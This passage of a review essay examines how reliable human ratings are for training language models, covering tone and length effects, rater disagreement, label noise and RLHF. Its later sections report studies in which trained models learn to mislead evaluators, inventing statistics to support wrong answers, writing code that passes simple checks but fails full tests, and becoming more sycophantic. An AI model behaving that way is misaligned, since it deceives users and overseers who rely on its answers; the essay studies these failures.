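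Majority voting also discards an error that only one of the four raters noticed. If each rater independently caught a fifth of the errors, majority voting would record only about a tenth. This may account for part of the crowdworkers' low error rates, but it is unlikely to explain why the rates fell as answers became more assertive.

In another check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Their poor overall impression seems to have influenced their judgement of the facts. Tone could affect these marks in a similar way by creating a good impression.

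### A preference for confident answers

Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality and their assertiveness. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.68, so they share about 46% of their variance. This strong correlation can't show whether raters liked answers for sounding sure or whether good answers tend to sound surer. Refusals may also contribute to it, because they are both hesitant and useless, and the cautious instruction raised their rate from 3.5% to 24%.

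In the earlier round, the overall scores depended most on whether the model had refused, and much less on whether crowdworkers had marked a factual error. Hosking and colleagues conclude that a single quality score under-represents factuality. They are probably right, but if crowdworkers were marking factual errors almost at random, those marks would have predicted the scores poorly even if raters cared a great deal about the truth.

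### When confidence is informative

Trusting a confident speaker makes sense if the speaker is usually more confident when right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) separated confidence that tracks correctness from confidence that does not, and both from length. Their main experiment had 179 participants from an online panel. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Some groups got multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and another got trivia.

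Each question had nine versions of the explanation, combining three levels of stated certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. The question and the model's answer were the same in every version. Each participant saw only one explanation per question, and the researchers balanced the versions across participants.

Participants gave higher estimates of the chance that an answer was correct when the model expressed more confidence, for every type of question and all three models. The researchers then kept only the responses in which the stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probability it assigned to its own answer. Participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in this subset than people who had read the models' ordinary explanations.

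Favouring confident wording is a mistake only when the wording doesn't track accuracy. Hosking and colleagues deliberately broke that link with hidden instructions. Training can also break it if a model learns that sounding sure gets higher ratings.

### Longer explanations and belief

Steyvers and colleagues found that length also raised people's confidence. Participants were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in answers with no explanation, and more confident still when the explanation was long. The answers with no explanation were about nine words long and included a statement of certainty. The short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words and the long ones 64 to 115, depending on the model.

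Participants believed longer explanations more but were no better at telling which answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

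This is the clearest evidence here that length can cause judging errors, since participants were estimating accuracy rather than stating a preference. But the longest explanations were only about a paragraph, and participants mostly lacked the knowledge to use the reasoning in them. When participants with multiple-choice questions also gave their own answers, they were right 51% of the time with one model and 45% with the other, compared with 52% and 47% for the models themselves. Readers who can follow the reasoning might get more from a longer explanation.

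### Programmers and ChatGPT's answers

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave 12 programmers pairs of answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers help one another. One answer in each pair came from the forum and the other from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5. Eleven of the programmers were students, though most called themselves proficient. They could run the code and search the web, except for the forum. Each participant had 20 minutes in total and got through about five questions.

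The researchers gave both answers the same fonts and code formatting so that appearance wouldn't reveal the source, but they didn't equalise length, tone or content. Across the 517 questions in the wider study, ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens and the human answers averaged 214.

Participants failed to recognise ChatGPT's incorrect answers as incorrect 39% of the time. When asked why, seven of the 12 said that the logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had convinced them. This fits what Steyvers and colleagues found. However, people don't always know what swayed them, and this study didn't compare the wrong answers with shorter versions of the same answers.

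However, the participants chose the human answer 65% of the time and rated human answers as more correct, concise and useful. They rated human and ChatGPT answers about equally comprehensive. Overall, then, they preferred the shorter answers, even though mistakes in the longer ones were often hard to notice. They also correctly guessed which answer was ChatGPT's about 81% of the time, so some of this preference may reflect distrust of the chatbot.

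When participants preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. This is weak evidence that they were drawn to errors, because five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the experiment were wrong. Someone who ignored correctness would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Length and style in public votes

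Analyses of public votes cover far more answers than these experiments, but the researchers don't control what voters see. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Chatbot Arena. It drops ties and reconstructs the text each voter could see when voting. Its main estimates use 127,092 votes on 116 models.

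They extended the usual model of pairwise votes, in which each language model has a strength, by adding the differences in style between the two answers:

P(voter prefers A) = σ(strength of A's model − strength of B's model + γ × difference in length + similar terms for other features)

A positive γ means the longer answer wins more often than the models' strengths predict. Because every model has its own strength, the estimate doesn't simply reflect some strong models writing long answers. The other terms covered formatting, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary, but none covered whether an answer was correct.

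A standard-deviation difference in length raised the odds of winning by 8.3%, which would give the longer of two otherwise equal answers about 52% of the votes. Bold text raised the odds by 11.0% and a more varied vocabulary by 16.8%, for about 53% and 54% of the votes. These effects are modest for a single vote, but they can change a model's rank considerably when many models are close together. After the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

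Extra length mattered much more when answers were short. A one-standard-deviation difference in length raised the odds by 44.6% among answers below the median length, compared with 6.3% among those above it. Hosking and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that crowdworkers preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. We would expect this levelling off if short answers often leave out something useful and long ones already contain most of it, but not if raters simply treated longer answers as better. Another possible explanation is that readers stop noticing length beyond a certain point.

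Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability benchmarks. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the index. The correlation fell to 0.703 when they adjusted for formatting, and to 0.635 when they also adjusted for length and language. If style were only a bias, removing its influence should have raised the correlation, so the adjustment may have removed some real quality along with any bias. The comparison is imprecise, though, and a model can do well on benchmarks while its longer answers mislead the people who vote for them.

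Raters didn't clearly favour formatting more on technical subjects. In a simpler analysis that left out length and language, bold text raised a response's odds of winning by 20.9% for natural science and technology, close to the 22.3% for all topics. The estimates were higher for law (43.9%) and health (36.0%), but highest for politics (63.7%), and those for smaller topics have wide margins of error.

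The site's operators warn in *compar:IA* (2026) that some users may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting. The votes offer some indirect support for this. With all the features in the model, bold text raised an answer's odds of being chosen by 15.8% when people voted after a single question, but by only 3.1% when they had asked at least two. The effect of length also fell, from 10.9% to 7.7%, though not by a statistically significant amount. People who continue a conversation may be reading more closely, but they also choose whether to continue, and their questions may differ from those of people who stop after one.

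These votes and the benchmark comparison don't show whether people prefer fuller answers or misjudge their quality. The site doesn't record who its voters are, so we also can't assume that they are non-experts.

### Standards that change over time

Much of the evidence on confidence and length dates from 2023 and 2024, when few people had much experience with chatbots. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, show that the public's standards were already rising. They analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, between models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who chose "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

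Newcomers don't fully explain the rise. Among 24,508 voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. They identified voters by network address, which may cover more than one person. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The rise persisted when they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of prompts.

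Voters became harder to satisfy, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. A "both are bad" vote from 2023 therefore doesn't mean quite the same as one from 2024, but choices between two answers seem more stable.

None of this shows that people became less impressed by length or confidence. "Both are bad" votes became more common even for models whose answers stayed about the same length, so longer answers aren't the cause. But Chen and colleagues didn't test whether voters' taste for length had changed. Voters may have demanded more from an answer, or they may have read it more closely and noticed more flaws. The researchers count both as becoming pickier, but only closer reading would make voters more accurate.

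### Whether experts share these tendencies

*JudgmentBench* provides the best evidence on experts and length. It estimates that length accounted for about 66% of attorneys' preference for the better answers, which were usually longer. To obtain this estimate, the researchers brought some of the attorneys back for 300 more comparisons. They left the better answer in each pair unchanged and had the model rewrite the lower-quality one to reverse which was longer.

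The estimate assumes that the effects of quality (*q*) and length (*l*) on the attorneys' choices add together. The better answer's advantage over chance is then *q* + *l* when it is longer and *q* − *l* when it is shorter. If *l* makes up 66% of *q* + *l*, *q* makes up only 34%, so *q* − *l* is negative. Once the better answer was the shorter one, the attorneys must therefore have leaned towards the answer that the model had written to a lower standard. If they had started from the 66.9% preference for better answers in the full dataset, they would have ended up choosing the better answer only about 45% of the time.

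A thorough legal answer may need more words, so the researchers don't call the preference for longer answers a bias, but they acknowledge that attorneys may have used length as a shortcut. The median comparison took less than two minutes, although the instructions allowed up to 20 minutes per evaluation.

Crowdworkers don't always favour length more than experts do. Xu and colleagues found that WebGPT's crowdworkers cited conciseness as decisive more often than experts did. The comparison was weak, and people who praise conciseness may still choose the longer answer on average. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that non-experts reward length while experts don't.

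In the other studies, people who knew more about a subject were not clearly better at judging answers. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between programmers' knowledge of a topic and whether they overlooked a wrong answer, although 12 people are too few to rule one out. In Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment, which used the models' ordinary explanations, participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly were not reliably better at estimating accuracy. With GPT-3.5's answers, for instance, their AUC was 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest, a difference that could be chance. Self-rated knowledge is a poor substitute for a qualification, so this result is weak evidence about real specialists.

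A preference for longer answers is therefore not specific to non-experts. The evidence that raters miss errors in confident answers comes from crowdworkers, and none of these experiments gave specialists the same answers in assertive and cautious versions. How quickly raters work may matter as much as their expertise. The crowdworkers typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers and the attorneys less than two on a comparison, while the programmers had about four minutes for each question.

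## What happens when a model is trained on such ratings?

Random mistakes in ratings don't necessarily make a model worse, because they largely cancel out over thousands of votes, and the developer only has to pay for more votes. But if many raters make the same mistake, a reward model learns it as if it were a preference, and further training favours answers that exploit it.

### Random errors

Suppose a careful rater would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and each label then flips with probability e, whatever the answers contain. A recorded vote for A can arise in two ways. Either the rater prefers A and the label survives, with probability p(1 − e), or she prefers B and the label flips, with probability (1 − p)e. Adding these gives

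P(recorded vote for A) = e + (1 − 2e)p

*ROPO* (2024) proves that a model fitted to such labels by direct preference optimisation, a method that skips the separate reward model, ends up with this probability instead of p. If p is above one half and e is below one half, this probability is also above one half, so random flips reduce A's lead over B without reversing it.

If each vote has a probability e of being flipped, the preferred response's lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of votes, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many votes. In general, the number of votes needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)².

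| Labels flipped | Recorded votes for A, if p is 80% | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 65% | 4 times |
| 40% | 56% | 25 times |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a result for training language models that implies the same multiplier. Its bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. This upper bound applies to a simplified kind of model and a training method adjusted to a known flip rate, so the table is only a rough guide to real training.

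When raters err independently on questions with right answers and evenly balanced labels, kappa equals (1 − 2e)², so the multiplier is 1 divided by kappa. If random slips caused all the disagreement behind a kappa of 0.4, a developer could make up for it by collecting two and a half times as many labels, and the only harm would be the added expense.

Reward models seem to tolerate a fair amount of random noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted 25% of the labels at random, and average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, fell only from 0.843 to 0.804. At 50%, it was 0.757. Accuracy at 100% was close to chance, which suggests that the corrupted labels were drawn at random rather than reversed, so many would have been right by luck. The study reports more damage in the reasoning category, but those scores don't fall steadily as noise increases (0.722, 0.619, 0.724 and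 0.668), so they are weak evidence that noise does more harm on technical material.

The study also found that systematic shifts in the labels did little harm, but it describes these as calibration errors. A rater who always says "much better" when she means "slightly better" still picks the right winner, but one who misses a bug may pick the wrong one.

### Shared errors

In real data, the flip rate varies between prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a common set of human preferences about chatbot answers, are noisy. If those were random flips, a developer would need about 21 times as many labels as with clean ones. No gold labels confirm the estimate, and some of the "noise" may be legitimate differences in taste. The paper also notes that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. This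 variation matters more than the average because the flip rate may exceed one half on some of those prompts.

Suppose raters compare a correct but plain answer with a polished one that contains a hidden error, and 70% of them miss the error and vote for the polished answer. The usual formula for converting votes into rewards then gives the wrong answer a reward about 0.85 points higher. Collecting a million votes instead of a hundred makes the estimate of this gap more precise but doesn't close it, because the correct answer still gets only about 30% of the votes.

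An average error rate can conceal pairs that raters usually label wrongly. If raters mislabel such pairs 70% of the time, and these make up a tenth of the data, a 10% error rate on the rest gives an overall rate of 16%. The reward model would rank that tenth of the pairs backwards however many labels it had, even though the random-error formula implies that about twice as many would be enough. Agreement wouldn't reveal the problem, since raters who are wrong 70% of the time agree as often as raters who are right 70% of the time.

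Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that stress could bias ratings even if every rater worked alone. If distressing work pushed most raters' judgements in the same direction, the change would remain in the average, whereas changes in different directions would average out. They set out a plan for testing this but haven't measured the effect. The same reasoning applies to a bug that most reviewers overlook or an assertive tone that puts them off checking.

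### Why training finds what raters miss

Once the reward model exists, developers adjust the language model to earn higher rewards, usually with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known solution to this problem:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. In an invented example, a model gives correct answers half the time, obviously wrong ones 45% of the time and convincingly wrong ones 5% of the time. Their rewards are 1, 0 and 1.5 respectively, so raters would choose a convincing wrong answer over a correct one about 62% of the time.

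| β | Correct | Obviously wrong | Convincingly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 1 | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| 2 | 72% | 9% | 20% |
| 4 | 57% | 1% | 42% |
| 8 | 15% | 0% | 85% |

Light training helps because it mostly removes errors that raters can see. Once those are gone, the model can raise the reward only by replacing correct answers with convincing wrong ones, so heavier training does harm. The average reward increases with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only the reward would not notice the harm.

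Rare answers that happen to exploit the raters' blind spot become common because they score well, even if the model has no intent to deceive. Shapira and colleagues show that training amplifies a flaw when flawed answers are over-represented among the high-reward ones, but has almost nothing to amplify if the starting model hardly ever produces the flaw. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers, without any further training, has a similar effect. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, and in their experiments the learned reward was often higher for sycophantic answers.

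The formula treats the reward as fixed and defined for every answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in practice the trained model may produce answers unlike any the reward model learned from, and the reward for those answers may then contain errors that no rater made.

The false positive rate can rise after training without the model getting worse. If convincing wrong answers in the example earned the same reward as correct ones, strong training would make the model correct 91% of the time, and raters would accept nearly all its remaining errors. An experiment has to measure correctness as well as approval to distinguish this case from the harmful one.

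### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on rewards meant to resemble human judgement, then asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had decided the gold label for each question. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests. The starting models, both long obsolete, were Llama-2-7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs.

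For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, a "task-specific" one trained on earlier human verdicts about arguments of this kind and a "general" one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave a program the full reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

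The evaluators for QuALITY were 35 people from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. All evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew which version of the model had produced an answer. The researchers had already rejected applicants who were careless or simply agreed with the model.

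| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluation error, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The false positive rates cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rates did not rise merely because training fixed the failures that were easy to spot.

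An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. If evaluators erred independently at that rate on every question, a majority of three would be wrong 63% of the time. Adding more evaluators would make the verdicts worse, because the error they share would reverse the correct order more often.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result doesn't depend on a few easily misled people. They also kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the questions, as before, and spending slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds against 540).

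### How wrong answers became more convincing

Before training, the question-answering model often made obvious mistakes, such as inventing irrelevant evidence or defending one answer at first and the other by the end. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence fit its argument. In one example, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained model also picked out passages from the text that seemed to support its answer, argued for the same answer throughout and made subtler errors about cause and effect.

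Wrong programs changed in a similar way. The earlier ones typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but some later ones passed all three to five tests the evaluator wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the problem's full tests, less than half as many as the earlier version, which had failed the evaluator's first test. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found them harder to read and relied more on their own tests. They were less likely to contain lines that crash on unusual input, which evaluators had learned to look for first.

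These examples were selected, so they don't show how common each change was. They do fit the mechanism, because in each case an error that evaluators could easily catch was replaced by one they couldn't.

### Problems with the experiment

The time limits made the evaluators' task very hard. A 5,000-token passage is perhaps 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary 250 words a minute. In three minutes an evaluator could read a fifth of it and had to rely on the argument for the rest. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the evaluators' ability. They also didn't vary the time allowed, so the study can't show how quickly the effect fades when raters are more careful.

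The programming reward is also open to objection because people didn't supply it. Training didn't encourage programs to pass the other 30 or so tests, so it's unsurprising that they came to pass simple tests and fail hard ones. The researchers defend the reward by pointing out that evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the two-test reward, 0.49 with true correctness and 0.63 with one another. The reward therefore resembled human judgement more than true correctness did, though the gap is modest.

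A more damaging criticism came in December 2025. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found problems that the published paper doesn't mention:

- In the question-answering set-ups, the reward model never saw the passage. It saw the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward plausibility but had no way to check correctness.
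- The language model saw only about the first 480 tokens of each passage during training. When the critics asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question, it said that between 86% and 89% did not.
- In programming, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

The question-answering model was therefore mostly guessing. On questions with two options, its accuracy with the general reward was about 50% both before and after training. In the critics' rerun, it learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing better for whichever answer it picks.

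Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then switched to Llama 3.1, gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to more than 70% along with the reward. When they again hid the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the language model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the older model or the original prompts must have contributed to the decline.

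Wen's team replied that the flaws were part of the design. They had built a "model organism", an artificial case for studying a problem, and had not instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They hid the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article. They added that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

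The critics have the stronger argument about what the question-answering results imply for ordinary RLHF. The original paper describes its training pipeline as standard, but a developer who noticed that the language model couldn't see the material would fix that before training. The earlier judges whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model also had aids that the reward model lacked, such as a tool that verified quotations. The opposing argument still has some merit, because a rater who has read a fifth of a passage is more like a reward model that has read none of it than like the gold label.

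Some of the study's findings still hold. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and had no human evaluators, so they don't know whether people would also have accepted more of the corrected model's wrong answers. As the earlier example shows, that can happen even while accuracy improves. They also think the cut-off text is unlikely to explain most of the programming result. The original human measurements remain valid. People with some skill and an incentive to be right accepted wrong answers more often after the model was trained, even if the training was unusual.

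As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the harm.

### Later experiments

Neither side disputes that training on human approval can reward misleading people. Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened in deployed systems, though through feedback from ordinary users rather than paid raters. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed a decline in a model's behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

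Training on ratings can teach a model something the raters never wanted, even when they make no mistakes. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) prepared a 7-billion-parameter model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse ones didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for raters, ranked the answers by quality. In pairs with otherwise similar content, it preferred the version without "AI" 79% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on its rankings scored the version with "AI" higher in 77% of such pairs. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

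Human raters produced similar data. In 36% of their comparisons, the chosen answer contained "AI" and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse happened in 1.3%. A vote records which answer won but not why, so a model trained on votes can learn to produce any feature that regularly appears in better answers. When the researchers made answers with and without "AI" equally good, the effect disappeared.

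Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and the keyword, so their experiment doesn't show how often such links arise on their own. One obvious candidate is a link between quality and length. In *JudgmentBench* the better legal answers were usually longer, so a reward model trained on accurate votes about them could learn to score longer answers higher even when they are no better.

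### Rewards that don't depend on ratings

Developers can leave raters out of the reward where a computer can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model gets a point if its program passes a set of tests or its final answer to a mathematics problem matches a reference. Persuasive tone and length add nothing to the reward. The method suits much of the code and mathematics for which ratings looked least reliable.

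Wen and colleagues' main programming experiment and its control were both early cases of training on automatic checks, with no human ratings. The control rewarded programs for passing every test, while the main experiment used only the two simplest, so the comparison between them is about the quality of the tests. Correctness rose and evaluators became better calibrated when the reward used all the tests, but evaluators accepted far more wrong programs when it used only two. An automatic check avoids raters' mistakes only if it covers the errors they would have missed.

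*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) identifies two possible sources of error in such a reward, an incorrect reference answer and a faulty program for comparing answers. It describes faulty programs as mostly fixable and incorrect references as the lasting problem, especially because errors in real references tend to be systematic rather than random.

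The distinction between random and shared error also applies to reference answers. Suppose the reference answer to a competition problem is a random number between 1 and 1,000, one of the kinds of noise the study tests. The model will almost never give that number, so the problem mostly wastes computing time. If the reference instead contains a mistake that people or models commonly make, the model will sometimes make the same mistake, be rewarded for it, and learn to make it more often. Shapira and colleagues therefore treat any bias in a verifiable reward as a failure to specify the task, whereas a bias in learned preferences may faithfully reflect what raters chose.

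Verifiable rewards also leave out whatever the check doesn't measure. When the question-answering model earned rewards only for picking the right option, its explanations remained unconvincing and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. An unconvincing explanation is safer than a persuasive wrong one, but it isn't much use to someone who wants to understand the answer. Similarly, Lean checks a proof but not the prose that accompanies it. No program can check most of what matters in a legal memo, a medical answer to an incomplete question or a long research report, so developers who want to reward those qualities still have to use someone's judgement.

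## Can shared guidelines make raters agree?

Developers who have to rely on human judgement can at least tell raters what to judge by. The guidelines may be a rubric for one question or one kind of task, or a model specification, which sets out how a developer's model should behave in general. The argument for them starts from the idea that every rater scores answers by a formula of her own, whether or not she could write it down. With two qualities, it might be:

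score = weight on accuracy × accuracy as she sees it + weight on thoroughness × thoroughness as she sees it

Raters may disagree because they weigh an answer's qualities differently, as the experts who ranked research reports for ScholarQA-CS2 did, or because they notice different things in the same answer. Guidelines can define the qualities and fix their weights, but general guidelines can't help a rater notice an error that she lacks the knowledge or time to find.

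In an invented example, answer A appears to merit 8 out of 10 for accuracy and 5 for thoroughness, while answer B appears to merit 6 and 8. Rater 1 gives accuracy 70% of the weight and prefers A by 7.1 to 6.6. Rater 2 gives it 40% and prefers B by 7.2 to 6.2. Both raters then get a new guideline that sets rater 1's weights as the standard. However, A contains a serious error, and any rater who finds it lowers A's accuracy score to 3, which makes B the better answer under either set of weights.

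| Who finds the error | Choices of raters 1 and 2 with their own weights | Choices with shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both | B, B | B, B |
| Only rater 1 | B, B | B, A |
| Neither | A, B | A, A |

The guideline sensibly makes rater 2 give more weight to accuracy. But if neither rater finds the error, both now choose the wrong answer, where before they disagreed. If only rater 1 finds it, the guideline creates a disagreement, because rater 2 had chosen the right answer only by favouring the more thorough one. Shared weights help when raters disagree because they want different things, so their usefulness depends on how often that is the cause.

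### How much disagreement is about standards

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of general chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four raters. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as disputed if raters favoured different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. Raters disputed 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

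With all ratings included, weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Both are far below the figure for NVIDIA's filtered HelpSteer3-Preference. Filtering may not explain the whole gap, because HelpSteer3-Preference also had different raters and instructions.

The researchers read 100 disputes from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. A dispute can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

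| Class | Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
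| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or mistaken answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' personal preferences rather than their mistakes. More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Guidelines could resolve many of these, for instance with a rule that raters should prefer the shorter of two answers with the same content, but they could resolve disagreements over a poem only by imposing an arbitrary preference.

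The reported share of disputes caused by errors may be an underestimate. If the researchers missed an error that had divided the raters, they would probably have attributed the dispute to style. The classification was also uncertain. When three of the researchers each labelled 50 more disputes per dataset, their kappa for naming exactly the same causes was just under 0.6.

It's also unclear whether the finding holds for technical answers. Both datasets consist mainly of open-ended requests from real users, and the study gives no separate figures for code, mathematics or expert questions. Its example of a dispute over errors is a number theory question, to which one answer proposed the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing primes that doesn't do what the user wanted. One example can't show how common such disputes are. The judges who marked olympiad-style proofs provide better evidence,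 because most of their disagreements came from overlooked errors. Guidelines may therefore resolve much of the disagreement about everyday answers but far less of it about proofs.

### Raters with rubrics and training

Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, gave raters extensive guidance for scoring answers by 31 models to 90 prompts on subjects such as Korean history, food and politics. For each answer, the raters had a rubric and a reference answer that represented the top score of 5. They also had 30 minutes of training on examples and had to justify each score. The 15 raters, five of them researchers on the study, were native Korean speakers with at least a bachelor's degree.

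Two raters scored each answer. Their scores matched on 52.2% of answers, differed by one point on 30.7% and by two or more on 17.1%. If raters had used all five scores equally often, they would have matched by chance on 20% of answers, so 52.2% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.40. This is close to the figures for physicians and for readers of research reports, who judged quite different material.

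The study had no comparison group without a rubric, so the guidance may still have helped. Prompts with the same combination of topic and reasoning skill shared a rubric, so it included little guidance specific to any one question. Raters spent an average of only two and a half minutes on each answer. Son and colleagues traced many of the larger gaps to signs of carelessness, such as a rater giving several answers the same score after a very brief look.

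Raters agreed most on the worst answers and less as the answers got better. If that pattern is general, a rubric that works well for weak models may produce less agreement as models improve, because raters will see fewer obviously bad answers.

Instructors on a computer science course in Germany put much more effort into grading. *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how they assessed students' research proposals against 36 criteria, each with two or three possible scores. One group of instructors graded the first few items together and then met every week to discuss difficult cases. A second group used the same guidelines, watched a training video and had a discussion with experienced colleagues. Grading a proposal took one to two hours, including written feedback.

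Two instructors independently graded each of 55 draft proposals. Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.20 across the criteria, but a weighted measure that gives partial credit for near misses averaged 0.79. Zyska and colleagues prefer the weighted measure because on several criteria more than 90% of proposals received the same score, which can make alpha misleadingly low.

But the weighted figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, and it gives substantial credit for near misses. With the usual weights, two instructors whose scores always differed by one point on a three-point scale would have a weighted agreement of 0.75 without ever agreeing exactly, so the average of 0.79 is less reassuring than it looks. Agreement also depended on what the instructors were judging. It was 0.97 for form and structure but 0.62 for methodology, the lowest of the nine groups of criteria.

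On one draft, both instructors noticed that the student hadn't clearly stated a research question. The flaw was in the rubric, but one instructor gave 1 point out of 2 and the other gave 0 because they differed about how serious it was. Examples of proposals that deserve a 1 might settle such cases. The total of 36 scores may also be more consistent than any single score.

Studies of legal grading are more encouraging. Nagl cites research that finds rubrics raise agreement among human graders, especially if the rubric has separate criteria, is written for the task and comes with sample answers or training. In a German mock exam in public law, marked on an 18-point scale, grades for the same script spread over an average of 5.25 points among markers without a points scheme and 2.94 points among those with one. The two groups had different markers, which may explain some of the difference.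 Still, the result suggests that the American law professors of 1968, who had no scoring guide, could have agreed more than they did.

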